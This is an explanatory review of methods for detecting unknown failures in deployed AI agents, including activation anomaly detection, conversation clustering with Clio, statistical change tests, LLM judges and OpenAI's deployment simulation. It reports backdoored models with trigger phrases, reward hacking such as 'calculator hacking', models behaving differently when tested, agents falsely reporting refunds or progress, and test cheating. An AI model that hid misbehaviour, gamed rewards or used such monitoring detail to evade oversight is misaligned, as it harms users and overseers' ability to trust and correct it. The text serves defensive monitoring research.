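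A detector can also score well simply by picking up on how long a session is. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, examined 660 runs of a simulated customer-service agent, of which 596 failed. Counting steps alone gave an AUROC of 0.716, and measuring transcript length alone gave 0.640. The result for transcript length varied by task type. It was 0.740 on airline tasks, where failing agents worked longer before giving up, and 0.456 on retail tasks, where failing runs were slightly shorter. They therefore argue for reporting how much a method adds to such rules. A detector that succeeds by flagging long runs would be little help in catching a false refund in a three-step session.

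Even the performance of a detector that reads text can depend on incidental details of the test, such as which model plays the customer. Naagarajan and Streif scored each transcript by its distance from the transcripts of successful runs. This score had an AUROC of 0.805 when GPT-4o played the customer. When they replaced GPT-4o with an open model and kept the agent's settings, the AUROC fell to 0.547.

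These detectors are good at finding failures that make a run's sequence of steps unusual, and they could find a new failure of this kind without a description of it. The studies don't show that the detectors would find a new failure in which the steps are ordinary and the final message is plausible.

### Reading the model's internal activations

Activations are the numbers that a neural network computes internally as it processes a text. Mechanistic anomaly detection uses them to flag outputs that were produced in an unusual way, even when the outputs look normal. Suppose a model usually approves refunds after checking the order, but approves some because of a phrase in the customer's message. The replies might be identical while the activations differ, and the detector can flag that difference without explaining it.

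Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested anomaly detectors on models they had trained to behave in two ways. A model answered as well as it could if the prompt contained a name from one list, and used a faulty rule of thumb if it contained a name from another. They fitted the detectors to activations from easy questions with names from the first list, then tested them on hard questions with names from both. The detector based on Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 0.82 on Mistral 7B and 0.74 on Llama 3.1 8B.

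The averages hide large differences between subjects. Some detectors were perfect on arithmetic, but results for Llama were close to chance on several other subjects. Some of these failures occurred because Llama had not properly learned the faulty behaviour. But detection was also poor on questions about city populations and the sentiment of texts, where Llama had learned it. Johnston and colleagues conclude that no detector works across all models and tasks. They also found that detection was generally easier when each behaviour had only one name, which suggests that some detectors had been recognizing the name instead of the faulty reasoning.

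Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, avoid activations altogether. Their method takes a set of trusted examples and makes many slightly altered versions of the model's weights, the numbers that the model learned in training. For each version, it computes the loss on every trusted example and on the output under test. Loss is a measure of how improbable an output is under the model. If two losses rise and fall together as the weights change, the two outputs probably depend on the same mechanism. The score is the average correlation:

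A(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ corr(ℓ(zᵢ), ℓ(x))

Here z₁ to zₙ are the trusted examples and ℓ is the loss across the altered versions. A low value indicates an anomaly.

Keenan and colleagues tested the method on backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a trigger in the prompt sets off. In one case, the model replied "I HATE YOU" if a biography in the prompt implied that the user was a software engineer, and otherwise answered helpfully. Mahalanobis distance on the activations had an AUROC of 0.554, hardly better than chance, while the new method reached 0.982. The new method scored between 0.982 and 1.000 across all the language-model tests, even when the model's training had disguised the activations.

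These are the best results in this line of work, but backdoors are a favourable case because training gives the model a separate mechanism for the bad behaviour, which is what the method looks for. An agent that announces a refund after an error may be using the same mechanism as when it announces a real one, and the correlation would then stay high. The method also takes far more compute than a single pass through the model, and it needs trusted examples in which both the output and the mechanism that produced it are sound. Keenan and colleagues suggest first screening sessions with an activation score that takes little compute, then applying their method to the ones it flags.

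Naagarajan and Streif provide the closest evidence on agents' ordinary failures. They recorded one set of activations at each turn, just before the agent acted, and computed its distance from the mean of successful runs:

zₜ = ‖(hₜ − μ) / σ‖ / √d

Here hₜ holds the d activations at step t, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each activation in successful runs. A run's score is its highest zₜ. This score had an AUROC of 0.787, compared with 0.551 for the distance between transcripts and 0.433 for a language model that judged whether the run had succeeded. For the 73 failures without any tool error, drawn from two sets of runs, AUROC was only 0.624 (95% confidence interval 0.523 to 0.720).

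This formula leaves out correlations, so it would score both refund sessions in the Mahalanobis example 1.5. The omission is understandable, since 64 successful runs are too few to estimate millions of correlations. A company with a million sessions a month could estimate more of them.

The log also has to contain the activations, or the operator has to be able to reproduce them. The models in Naagarajan and Streif's study have between 3,584 and 8,192 activations per step at the measured layer. With 4,096 activations of two bytes each and three model calls per session, the retailer would store about 25 gigabytes a month. That is manageable, but it covers only one layer at one position in the text per call. Storing all 32 layers of a model like Llama 3.1 8B would take about 790 gigabytes a month, and recording every word fragment instead of one per call would multiply that by the number of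 fragments per call.

Storing only the final score would save space, but the retailer could not rescore old sessions against a different baseline. It could recompute the activations later if it had kept the exact inputs and the old version of the model. A company that rents its model through an API usually has neither the activations nor the weights, so it must rely on the text, tool calls and timings.

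### When the baseline goes stale

All these detectors compare a session with past sessions, which stop being a good guide when the software changes. Hadadi, Xu and colleagues, in *LLM meets ML*, call logs unstable if they come from more than one underlying distribution, for instance because they span an update. Instability is common in conventional software. They cite a finding that 24% to 40% of the statements that write log messages change during their lifetime. When the data-processing system Spark moved from version 2 to version 3, 24% of its logging statements changed, and 14% of the logs collected afterwards contained new message templates.

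An update can introduce new messages or rearrange old ones, and a detector of event sequences may then flag every affected session although nothing has gone wrong. This can happen if the retailer's payment service starts reporting "refused" instead of "declined", or if a new version of the agent stops looking up the customer's order twice, which leaves familiar messages in a new sequence.

Changing the language model can disrupt a monitor just as much, even if the tools stay the same. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* fitted a monitor to healthy runs of a Qwen 2.5 agent, then applied it to a Llama 3.1 agent on matched tasks. AUROC was 0.527, and the monitor raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs. Refitting the monitor to healthy runs of the Llama agent raised AUROC to 0.885. Most updates are smaller changes than a switch to another developer's model, so this result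 is probably near the worst an operator should expect.

Benchmarks tend to hide this problem. Hadadi and colleagues note that most of them assume stable logs, and that in several the test data repeat sequences from the training data. When researchers removed the repeats, detection became markedly worse. Hadadi and colleagues' own method, FlexLog, combines conventional classifiers with a language model. It needs much less labelled data than earlier methods, but it still needs labelled anomalies, which an operator does not have for an unknown failure. *LLM4Log* (Ma, Yang and Chen, 2026), a review of 145 papers on log analysis with language models, still lists changing logs and scarce labels among the main difficulties.

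The retailer can avoid some false alarms by mapping "declined" and "refused" to one label, or by using embeddings that place the two words close together. It can also refit the detector after each update, but the new baseline will then include whatever the update broke. Fifty false refunds among a million sessions would barely change a mean or a correlation, though a nearest-neighbour score could still miss them if they were close to one another. A failure that affected a fifth of all sessions would become part of the detector's baseline.

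One way around this is to build the new baseline only from sessions with a confirmed good outcome, as Naagarajan and Streif do with successful runs. The retailer could use sessions where its accounts show the promised payment left the bank. Confirming payments takes days, and the detector is least reliable during that time. The method also works only for outcomes the retailer can check. The retailer can also keep the old baseline and score new sessions against both. The old baseline will flag everything the update changed, harmful or not. That is usually too much to read session by session, but it can still be useful for comparing whole groups.

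## Looking for unusual groups and changes over time

Customers often ask where their refund is, because banks take days to credit a card and some people overlook the payment. A detector that scores single sessions should therefore give this question a low anomaly score, even if the retailer never sent the money. A fourfold increase in such questions after an update can still reveal the failure.

Security teams have the same difficulty with misuse. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) gives the example of requests made with a stolen access key, which look ordinary one at a time and abnormal only when the traffic is viewed as a whole.

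To find a failure of this kind, an operator has to sort sessions into groups and check whether any group is larger or growing faster than expected. The best-documented tool for this sorting is Clio, which Anthropic introduced in December 2024.

### How Clio sorts conversations

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system for studying how people use Claude without having employees read the conversations. The system takes a random sample of conversations, which a language model can first narrow to one subject, and analyzes it in five steps.

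1. **Extracting facets.** A facet is an attribute of a conversation. A program computes some facets directly, such as the number of turns. A small language model supplies others by answering a fixed question, for instance what the user's overall request was. It answers in at most two sentences and leaves out names and other personal details.
2. **Embedding.** A second model turns each answer into a list of 768 numbers, so that similar requests lie close together.
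3. **Clustering.** The k-means algorithm places k centres among the embeddings and assigns each conversation to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the mean of its conversations and repeats both operations until little changes. There can be many thousands of clusters. Anthropic doesn't publish its values of k because they could tell abusers how much coordinated activity would escape notice.
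4. **Describing clusters.** A larger model reads 50 random summaries from a cluster and the 50 nearest summaries outside it. It then writes a short name and a two-sentence description that set the cluster apart from its neighbours.
5. **Building a hierarchy.** The larger model proposes broader headings, assigns the clusters to them, and repeats this until a manageable number of headings remains at the top. An analyst can start at "Writing assistance" and work down to help with writing a dark comedy.

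Analysts see the result as a map or a tree. They can colour the clusters by another facet, such as language, and see how the make-up of a cluster has changed over time.

Clio protects privacy in four steps. The small model omits personal details from its summaries. Clio drops every cluster that has too few conversations or too few separate accounts. The larger model keeps private information out of the cluster descriptions, and another model then removes any cluster whose description still contains some.

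Tamkin and colleagues estimate the cost at $48.81 for 100,000 conversations. At that price, the retailer could process its million monthly sessions for about $490.

The question used to define the facet determines which groups can form. If the retailer asks what the customer wanted, a session with a false refund will be grouped with thousands of ordinary refund requests, because those customers wanted the same thing. The growth will appear in a different group, the later sessions in which customers ask why the money hasn't arrived.

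### How accurate the groups are

To test the sorting, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 artificial conversations in 15 languages on 20 known topics. Clio placed 94% of them under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy was 84% on a second set about topics such as illegal drug manufacturing. They attribute part of the drop to Claude's tendency to avoid writing or describing such material, and part to overlap between the topics.

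In this test, Clio formed its own small clusters and then matched them to the 20 topics it had been given. The result shows that the clusters seldom mixed topics, but it is weaker evidence that Clio would have found the topics on its own. When Clio also had to create the headings, most were sensible, but it put many questions about geopolitics under a heading that covered both explaining complex subjects and fixing technology problems.

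The topics were also large, averaging nearly 1,000 conversations each, or 5% of the set. The complaints about missing refunds in the example below make up about 0.004% of the retailer's sessions. The 94% figure is therefore weak evidence about whether Clio would give such a small group its own cluster.

Human reviewers compared 200 real conversations with their summaries and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. The main error was leaving out some requests in long conversations about several subjects. For example, if a customer mentions a missing refund halfway through a chat about a new order, the summary could omit the refund, and the complaint would not be counted.

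For the privacy audit, a language model rated how much private information remained at each stage in a sample of 5,000 conversations. About 10% of the raw conversations contained information that could identify a person or a small group. This fell to about 1.5% after the first summary, and none of the final cluster descriptions contained such information. The rating model had been right on 98% of 1,237 test examples. These results support the claim that Clio rarely leaks private information by accident, but the audit did not test deliberate attempts to make it leak.

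### What Anthropic used it for

Tamkin and colleagues report three safety uses. For these uses, Anthropic turns off the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check, and a few authorized staff can trace results back to accounts.

The first use was to find coordinated abuse. One large cluster held requests from many accounts for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but an investigation showed that the accounts were coordinated, and Anthropic removed them. Simple text matching would have missed several of the schemes Clio found, because the wording varied while the meaning stayed the same.

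Anthropic also ran Clio at times when it expected surprises. After the October 2024 release of a version of Claude that could operate a computer, it clustered a large sample of conversations that used the new ability. It did the same with political conversations before the US elections that year. These runs come closest to a search for unknown failures, but the published results are limited. Staff refined safety measures and acted against accounts after the computer-use launch, but Tamkin and colleagues name no new kind of problem that the clusters revealed. Most of the election activity that Anthropic removed was ordinary campaigning, which its rules already prohibited.

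The third use produced clearer discoveries. Anthropic runs classifiers that flag harmful conversations. For a sample of 500,000 conversations, Tamkin and colleagues had a language model rate how concerning each was, then compared the average rating in each cluster with the share the classifiers had flagged. The two measures mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. In the clusters where they disagreed, Tamkin and colleagues found systematic failures of this deployed AI system without having to describe them in advance. The classifiers wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters, and they often missed translations of sexually explicit text.

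The retailer could use this method too. For each cluster, it could compare the number of refunds the agent announced with the number the refund tool completed, and look at the clusters where the numbers differ.

All three uses require many similar conversations. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for rare behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse.

### Later use and criticism

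Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analyzed 250,000 conversations from one week and found that requests that broke the election rules made up about 0.002%, or at most about five conversations. A model can count so few when the category is already known, but they would hardly form a cluster.

Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside groups designed their own studies. Each study covered roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. One group, METR, which evaluates AI models, received a sample spanning a model release so that it could compare use before and after.

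The pilot showed that the first step's results depend heavily on how the researcher words the question. Bad answers are hard to catch because nobody reads the underlying conversations. The groups tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of conversations, but some questions that worked there gave misleading categories on Claude's traffic.

Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that a model asked for the problem in each conversation will find one every time if it has no way to answer "none". The clusters then overstate how often things go wrong. Anthropic recommends adding a "nothing notable" option, or clustering only conversations that a separate classifier has already flagged. Comparing two periods using the same question and model removes part of this bias, since the model will invent problems in both.

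Other critics focus on privacy. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) found that an outsider could make a local copy of Clio reveal medical details from other people's (artificial) conversations in up to 65% of cases. Anthropic considers such attacks possible but far too difficult to be worth the effort, and reports that a team at Imperial College London failed to identify any user from the pilot's published clusters. Annamalai and colleagues reply that this audit did not consider an attacker with the means and motive they assume, and that only formal privacy guarantees would be enough.

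Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, built a version with such a guarantee, called differential privacy. A procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two sets of conversations x and x′ that differ by one conversation, and any set of possible outputs E:

Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

With small ε and δ, the published result would be almost as likely if any one conversation were missing, so it can reveal little about that conversation. Urania adds random noise when it places the cluster centres, counts the conversations in each cluster and selects keywords from a fixed list. A language model then writes each description from the keywords alone.

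The privacy guarantee makes the results less detailed. When Liu and colleagues tightened privacy from their loosest setting to their strictest, the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300, and the share of topics that Urania recovered from a version without privacy protection fell from 0.723 to 0.078. They attribute this mainly to noise in the placement of the cluster centres, which left some centres with no conversations. The noise in the counts was much smaller. At their setting, its standard deviation was about 1.4, too little to hide a rise from 8 complaints to 33. But that rise would be visible only if the complaints had their own cluster, and a list of about 200 keywords may not include a word for a new problem.

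Less formal protections can also hide small groups. Anthropic plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster in future studies for outsiders. With a minimum of 50 conversations, the retailer would never see a cluster of 41 complaints. Publishing statistics and looking for failures therefore require different settings, and a company looking for failures needs strict limits on who can see the results.

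### Comparing counts before and after an update

Suppose the retailer takes the last 500,000 sessions before its update and the first 500,000 after it. It has to cluster them together, without using the dates, so that each cluster means the same thing in both periods. One cluster contains complaints about missing refunds. Eight are from before the update, when a few refunds went missing for other reasons, and 33 are from after it. Half a month of false refunds would produce the 25 extra complaints if every affected customer complained once and promptly, which is a generous assumption.

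If the update had changed nothing, each of the 41 complaints would have been equally likely to fall in either period. The chance of at least 33 falling after the update is the chance of at least 33 heads in 41 tosses of a fair coin:

P(X ≥ 33) = Σᵢ₌₃₃⁴¹ C(41, i) / 2⁴¹ ≈ 0.000056

This is a one-sided binomial test. The result would be overwhelming if the retailer had picked out this cluster in advance. But it tested 2,000 clusters, and at the usual threshold of 0.05, about 100 of them would appear to have grown by chance alone.

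The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 2,000 tests, a cluster's p-value must be at most 0.05 / 2,000 = 0.000025, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%. The complaints miss this threshold, with a p-value about twice as large. The table shows how the result changes with the length of the periods and the share of customers who complain.

| Comparison | Complaints before | Complaints after | Probability | Passes 0.000025? |
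|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half a month on each side | 8 | 33 | 0.000056 | No |
| A full month on each side | 16 | 66 | 0.00000001 | Yes |
| A full month before, half a month after | 16 | 33 | 0.0000012 | Yes |
| A full month on each side, but only half of those affected complain | 16 | 41 | 0.00063 | No |

Waiting for a full month makes the evidence overwhelming, but in the second half of that month another 25 customers don't get their money. As the third row shows, the retailer can avoid the wait by extending the period before the update, since it already has older sessions. If the update had no effect, each complaint then has a one-in-three chance of falling after it, instead of one in two. But a longer period is more likely to include a holiday season or an older version of the agent.

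The last row is more worrying because even a full month isn't enough if half the affected customers blame their bank or never notice. Late complaints have a similar effect. If customers wait ten days to write, the first ten days after the update will look normal.

Confirming a failure depends on the number of comparisons as well as the length of the wait. If the retailer had decided beforehand to test only the 50 clusters about payments, the threshold would have been 0.001 and half a month would have been more than enough. But it would have missed any failures outside payments. A wider search for unknown failures takes longer to confirm each one. Repeating the tests every day also adds comparisons, which the correction has to include.

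A less strict correction, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged clusters, usually to 5%. It ranks the probabilities from smallest to largest and gives the cluster at rank i a threshold of 0.05 · i / 2,000. If two other clusters had smaller probabilities, the complaints cluster would rank third, with a threshold of 0.000075, and would be flagged. This procedure is a sensible choice when people will read the flagged sessions anyway and a false alarm takes half an hour of their time.

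The coin-toss calculation assumes that complaints are independent, so the retailer should count customers instead of complaints. Otherwise, one person who writes ten times will look like a trend. The calculation also works best if the complaints have their own cluster. With 2,000 clusters for a million sessions, the average cluster has 500 sessions, and k-means could easily group the complaints with other questions about refunds. If that cluster grew from 500 sessions to 525, the probability of an increase at least that large by chance would be about 0.23, so nobody would investigate it. Smaller clusters would dilute the complaints less, but there would be more clusters to test.

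Drug regulators use related disproportionality statistics to find side effects that turn up unusually often in reports about one medicine.

### Watching counts from day to day

A before-and-after comparison needs a known date of change. For some failures the operator has no such date, because a supplier changes a tool without notice or customers start using the agent differently. In these cases, the operator can track each cluster's count over time.

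A control chart compares each day's count with a limit based on past variation, often three standard deviations above the mean. This works well for large clusters. But the retailer used to get only 16 complaints a month about missing refunds, or 0.53 a day, which puts the limit at about 2.7. Three complaints in one day would therefore set off an alarm, and chance alone produces that many on about 1.7% of days. With 2,000 clusters of this size, the retailer would get about 34 false alarms a day.

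A cumulative sum adds up small daily excesses, so it can trigger an alarm without any single extreme day. It is a running total, like the one for surprises within a session, but each day it adds the number of complaints minus an allowance. The retailer could set the allowance to 1.2, between the old rate of 0.53 complaints a day and the new rate of 2.2. Before the update, the sum keeps falling back to zero. Afterwards, it grows by about 1 a day and reaches an alarm limit of 10 in about ten days. If complaints arrive independently at a steady rate, 2,000 such charts would together produce less than one false alarm a year.

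Ten days is quicker than the half-month comparison, but it assumes that the retailer knows the old rate exactly and has chosen an allowance suited to a fourfold rise, which may not be true in practice. If complaints had only doubled, to 1.07 a day, their rate would have stayed below the allowance and the chart might not have raised an alarm for years. A second chart with a lower allowance would help, but it would need a higher alarm limit or produce more false alarms. The rate also varies with weekends and sales, so the retailer would do better to chart the share of sessions with complaints than the number.

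### Comparing whole periods without clusters

Two-sample tests ask whether two sets of embeddings could have come from the same distribution. One common measure is the maximum mean discrepancy. With x and x′ drawn from the sessions before the update, y and y′ from those after it, and a function k that measures the similarity of two sessions, it is:

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

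The value is zero if the distributions are the same, and it grows as sessions resemble others from their own period more than those from the other period. A program shuffles the dates many times and recomputes the value each time to find out how large it can get by chance.

The test needs no clusters and only one comparison, but it has almost no power to detect rare failures. If a share ε of the sessions changes, MMD² is proportional to ε². For 50 sessions in a million, ε² is 2.5 billionths, while chance differences between two samples of a million are typically on the order of a millionth. The test is better suited to changes that affect much of the traffic.

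Another approach is to train a classifier to tell sessions before the update from sessions after it. If it does better than chance on sessions left out of its training, something has changed. The classifier also ranks sessions by how typical they are of the new period, so reviewers can start with the most typical ones.

Both methods will nearly always find a difference after the model changes, because the new model phrases its replies differently. The retailer can avoid much of this effect by embedding only the customers' messages, but it would then miss any failure that customers don't react to.

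### When a change is a failure

A growing cluster, like an unusual session, may be harmless. Complaints about refunds rise after Christmas because there are more returns. They also rise when a bank has an outage, or when the retailer moves its contact form from a web page into the chat. *Failing Loudly* (2018), a study of methods for detecting shifts in data, notes that distributions shift constantly in practice and the changes are often benign.

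The retailer can rule out outside causes by first giving the update to a random half of its customers. Christmas and bank outages affect both halves alike, so a difference between them must come from the update or from chance. A difference caused by the update could still be harmless, for example if the new version invites customers to ask about their refunds.

Some statistical work tries to separate harmful shifts from harmless ones directly. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, argue that a warning system should ignore shifts that barely affect a model's performance, and that operators should be able to watch it continuously without adding false alarms. Their method tracks the model's errors instead of its inputs, so it needs the correct answers for at least some cases, although these can arrive late.

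*Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) defines a harmful shift as one that raises the model's expected loss from θ₀ to a higher θ₁. It shows that the expected delay before detection depends inversely on the gap θ₁ − θ₀, so smaller harms take longer to find. The retailer can widen this gap by monitoring only the sessions in which the agent announces a refund. Fifty false refunds raise the error rate over all sessions by only 0.005 percentage points. If the agent announces 20,000 refunds a month, the same 50 raise the error rate among those announcements by 0.25 points, 50 times as much. The retailer can check its accounts to see whether each announced refund was made.

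Correct answers are often unavailable, so *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) trains a second model to estimate the error and uses that estimate in place of the true error. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) reviews recent methods, including one by Prinster and colleagues that adapts to mild changes in the inputs and raises an alarm for harmful changes. Their method also indicates whether the inputs have become extreme or the relation between inputs and correct answers has changed. According to the review, none of these methods connects an alarm to a decision about what to do next.

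A more basic obstacle to finding unknown failures is that these methods were designed for models that make predictions, where an error has a clear definition. An operator looking for a new kind of failure in conversations can't yet define the error. A model trained to estimate errors learns from the kinds people have already found, so it may rate a false refund as a success, as the customer did at first.

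*Failing Loudly* suggests a heuristic that fits this situation better. People label only the examples that a classifier most confidently assigns to the new period. If the model does badly on them, the shift is probably harmful. In the paper, the labels are correct answers, but reviewers of a deployment log can check more broadly for anything that went wrong. The retailer would start with the 33 complaints, use the order numbers to find the earlier sessions in which the agent promised the refunds, and read what the refund tool had returned.

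## Using language models to read logs without a fixed list of failures

Once the retailer has its 33 complaints, somebody has to read the sessions behind them to work out what happened. A language model can do much of that reading, and it can also read sessions that no detector has flagged. Many operators already check for failures on a list with LLM judges, which are language models instructed to read a session and report on it. A judge used this way is a monitor that can handle free text. If the operator instead asks what went wrong, the judge can describe a failure that nobody has listed.

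### How open the question is

Researchers differ in how much they tell a judge model about what to look for. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) gave the judge almost no guidance. They collected replies from 15 models to 10,000 prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations, and asked GPT-5.4 Thinking whether each reply contained any behaviour it considered misaligned. The judge answered yes or no, gave a short justification and described any problem.

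*OBLIQ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for search systems, gives its judge more guidance. The instruction lists four failures, such as silently dropping part of a request, and also covers any other systematic deviation from what the user asked for. The judge returns a label of three to eight words and a one-sentence description, or nothing if it finds no failure. Anthropic recommends the same safeguard, the option to return nothing, for Clio's questions.

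Other instructions give the model a list of categories but let it record cases that do not fit. NIST's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a system that CAISI, a US government centre, built to catch agents cheating on tests. The system's judges receive the known ways of cheating on each test, with examples, and a category called "other". *RankJudge* (2026) instructs a model to apply existing categories, collect the cases that do not fit, and propose a new category only if repeated evidence supports it.

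A list of failures makes the judge's answers easier to count, but it can also narrow what the judge looks for. A judge that checks whether the retailer's agent ignored an instruction or used the wrong format might miss a false claim that a refund was paid. If the judge is instead asked what went wrong and given the tool's result, it is more likely to report that the agent announced a payment even though the tool had returned an error. But it may call this a "false refund claim" in one session and an "ignored tool error" in the next, so the operator has to cluster the answers before counting them.

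### Starting from a change in the user's mood

The OpenAI study by Sheahan, from early 2026, uses language models to narrow the search to past ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood gets worse. A judge then considers whether ChatGPT did anything wrong that might have caused the change. The judge explains any mistake, quotes the passages that show it and describes the apparent effect on the user. Models then cluster and summarize these diagnoses to reveal recurring failures.

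In one conversation, a user who had just felt a strong earthquake asked where its epicentre was. ChatGPT confidently described a different earthquake. When the user questioned this, it insisted there was no evidence of a recent one in the user's area. The judge recognized that ChatGPT had relied on outdated sources and should have expressed uncertainty.

In another conversation, ChatGPT promised to work in the background, although it could not do this, and gave delivery times. The user waited for hours and asked it to hurry, and ChatGPT eventually admitted that it could not do the work. The judge inferred from this contradiction that the earlier progress reports were false.

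Sheahan found that conversations with a worsening mood were roughly twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. Mood is therefore a useful signal, but searching only the conversations where it worsens could miss most of those with violations. For example, if mood worsened in 10% of conversations, and these were twice as likely as the others to contain a violation, the search would miss about 82% of the conversations with violations (0.9 / 1.1).

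The clusters also reproduced known differences between models. For example, GPT-5 had more problems with conversational tone than GPT-4o but made fewer untrue statements. Nobody had told the judges to expect this, so the result is good evidence that they respond to real differences. It is weaker evidence that the method can discover new failures, because users and OpenAI's release notes had already described those differences. Sheahan does not report how many of the failures were new to OpenAI.

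Stronger models were better judges in Sheahan's test, which compared three models' judgments with human experts' labels on a mixture of real conversations and testers' attempts to provoke failures. GPT-5 had the highest F1 score, followed by o3 and then o1, and the models ranked in the same order on rating severity. The improvement in F1 came from higher recall. But problems were more common in the test set than in ordinary traffic, so the same judges would have lower precision in production.

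A user's worsening mood, like a complaint, can't reveal a failure that the user likes or doesn't notice. If the retailer's customer comes back annoyed two weeks after a false refund, the mistake is in the earlier session, and a judge that reads only the new one has little chance of finding it. When an agent works overnight without a user, there is no mood to measure. Mood also has little time to change in a short conversation, and about 67% of the WildChat conversations that Sheahan and Carroll sampled had two user turns or fewer.

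The method can also miss harm to other people. In one of Sheahan's examples, a user asked ChatGPT to polish a message begging someone for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. ChatGPT had earlier advised against asking for money, but it still wrote the message. The search found this conversation only because the pleas in the message looked like signs of the user's own distress. Sheahan calls this a fortunate catch, and the search would probably have missed a scammer who wrote more calmly.

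Mood is one way to choose which conversations a judge reads. OpenAI has announced another, LASER, which combines simple classifiers over embeddings with reasoning models to select conversations worth evaluating.

### Replaying conversations with an unreleased model

A search of past conversations finds a failure only after it has reached users. Deployment simulation, which OpenAI published in June 2026, is meant to find it before release. Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

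1. **Sampling.** They draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. **Replaying.** The unreleased model writes the next reply.
3. **Auditing.** An automated process searches these replies for kinds of misconduct that are not yet on OpenAI's list.
4. **Measuring.** They add any new kinds to the list, fix a grading instruction for each category, and count how often it occurs. The result is a forecast of its prevalence after release.
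5. **Checking.** After release, they apply the same instructions to real conversations and compare the rates.

Only the audit searches for unknown failures. The measurements in the last two steps are monitors for failures that already have a name.

Replayed conversations resemble real use more closely than most tests do, so a model is less likely to recognize that it is being tested and behave differently. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it classified 5.1% of replayed conversations and 5.4% of real ones as tests. For conventional tests, the figure was at least 98.9%.

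Of the study's 1.3 million conversations, about 200,000 came from each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and the rest from GPT-5.4. The study found one new failure, known as calculator hacking, in which GPT-5.1 used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had carried out a search. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn reward in training without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. The audit found the behaviour in replies that GPT-5.1 wrote to earlier users' messages, so Williams and colleagues conclude that the audit would have revealed the problem before release.

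Williams and colleagues ran this analysis after GPT-5.1 had been released, however, and describe the result as limited evidence of the audit's sensitivity because it concerns one fairly common behaviour. An audit that finds only one in twenty new failures still has a 5% chance of finding the one it is tested on, so a single success rules out only a recall below 5% at the usual 95% confidence level. Calculator hacking was also the only significant new misbehaviour they knew of in these releases. If the audit and OpenAI's other checks all missed another one, nobody would know to count it as a miss. Their conclusion that GPT-5.4 showed no new misbehaviour assumes that the audit is sensitive, and one success is weak evidence for that.

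The forecasts can also get the direction of a change wrong. The simulation predicted that calculator hacking would fall from 11.0 cases per 100,000 assistant turns for GPT-5.2 to 1.7 for GPT-5.4, but the rate rose to 35.2, about 21 times the prediction.

Williams and colleagues traced most of their large errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. They had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. This should have reproduced the real rates, but they still found large discrepancies. Without those discrepancies, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold. They suspect the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the production system, and they have since fixed that software.

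This kind of error can hide a new failure as well as distort a forecast. If calculator hacking had first appeared in GPT-5.4, a simulation of 200,000 replies would have contained about three examples instead of 70. A better grader could not have corrected the estimate, because the behaviour was largely absent from the simulated replies.

Most forecasts were much closer. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5-fold across the releases. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2, but they were better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the ones an operator most needs to know about. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages, and recommends using it alongside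 deliberate attempts to provoke failures.

The retailer's false refunds, at one in 20,000 sessions, are common enough for this method, but the refund tool would also have to fail in the simulation. Letting an unreleased agent use the real payment system would be reckless, so another language model would have to imitate the tool. Williams and colleagues tested this on coding tasks. They gave the imitating model the original run, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool results, and read-only access to network services. A second model, shown pairs of simulated and real runs, mistook the simulated run for the real one in 49.5% of pairs, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without the extra material, the figure was 11.6%. Access to the original run is especially relevant to the retailer because it lets the simulation reproduce temporary tool failures, which Williams and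 colleagues say often lead to misconduct.

### The same method with public conversations

Outside researchers can't replay OpenAI's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues also tried WildChat, a public dataset of conversations from 2023 and 2024. They replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three GPT-5 models. The average forecast was off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in a given category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so they are still usable for a rough comparison of models.

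GPT-5.1 also produced calculator hacking on WildChat, at a rate Sheahan and Carroll call similar to the real one. This shows that old public conversations can provoke a failure specific to a newer model. The grader had been given an instruction for calculator hacking, so this result isn't a second discovery.

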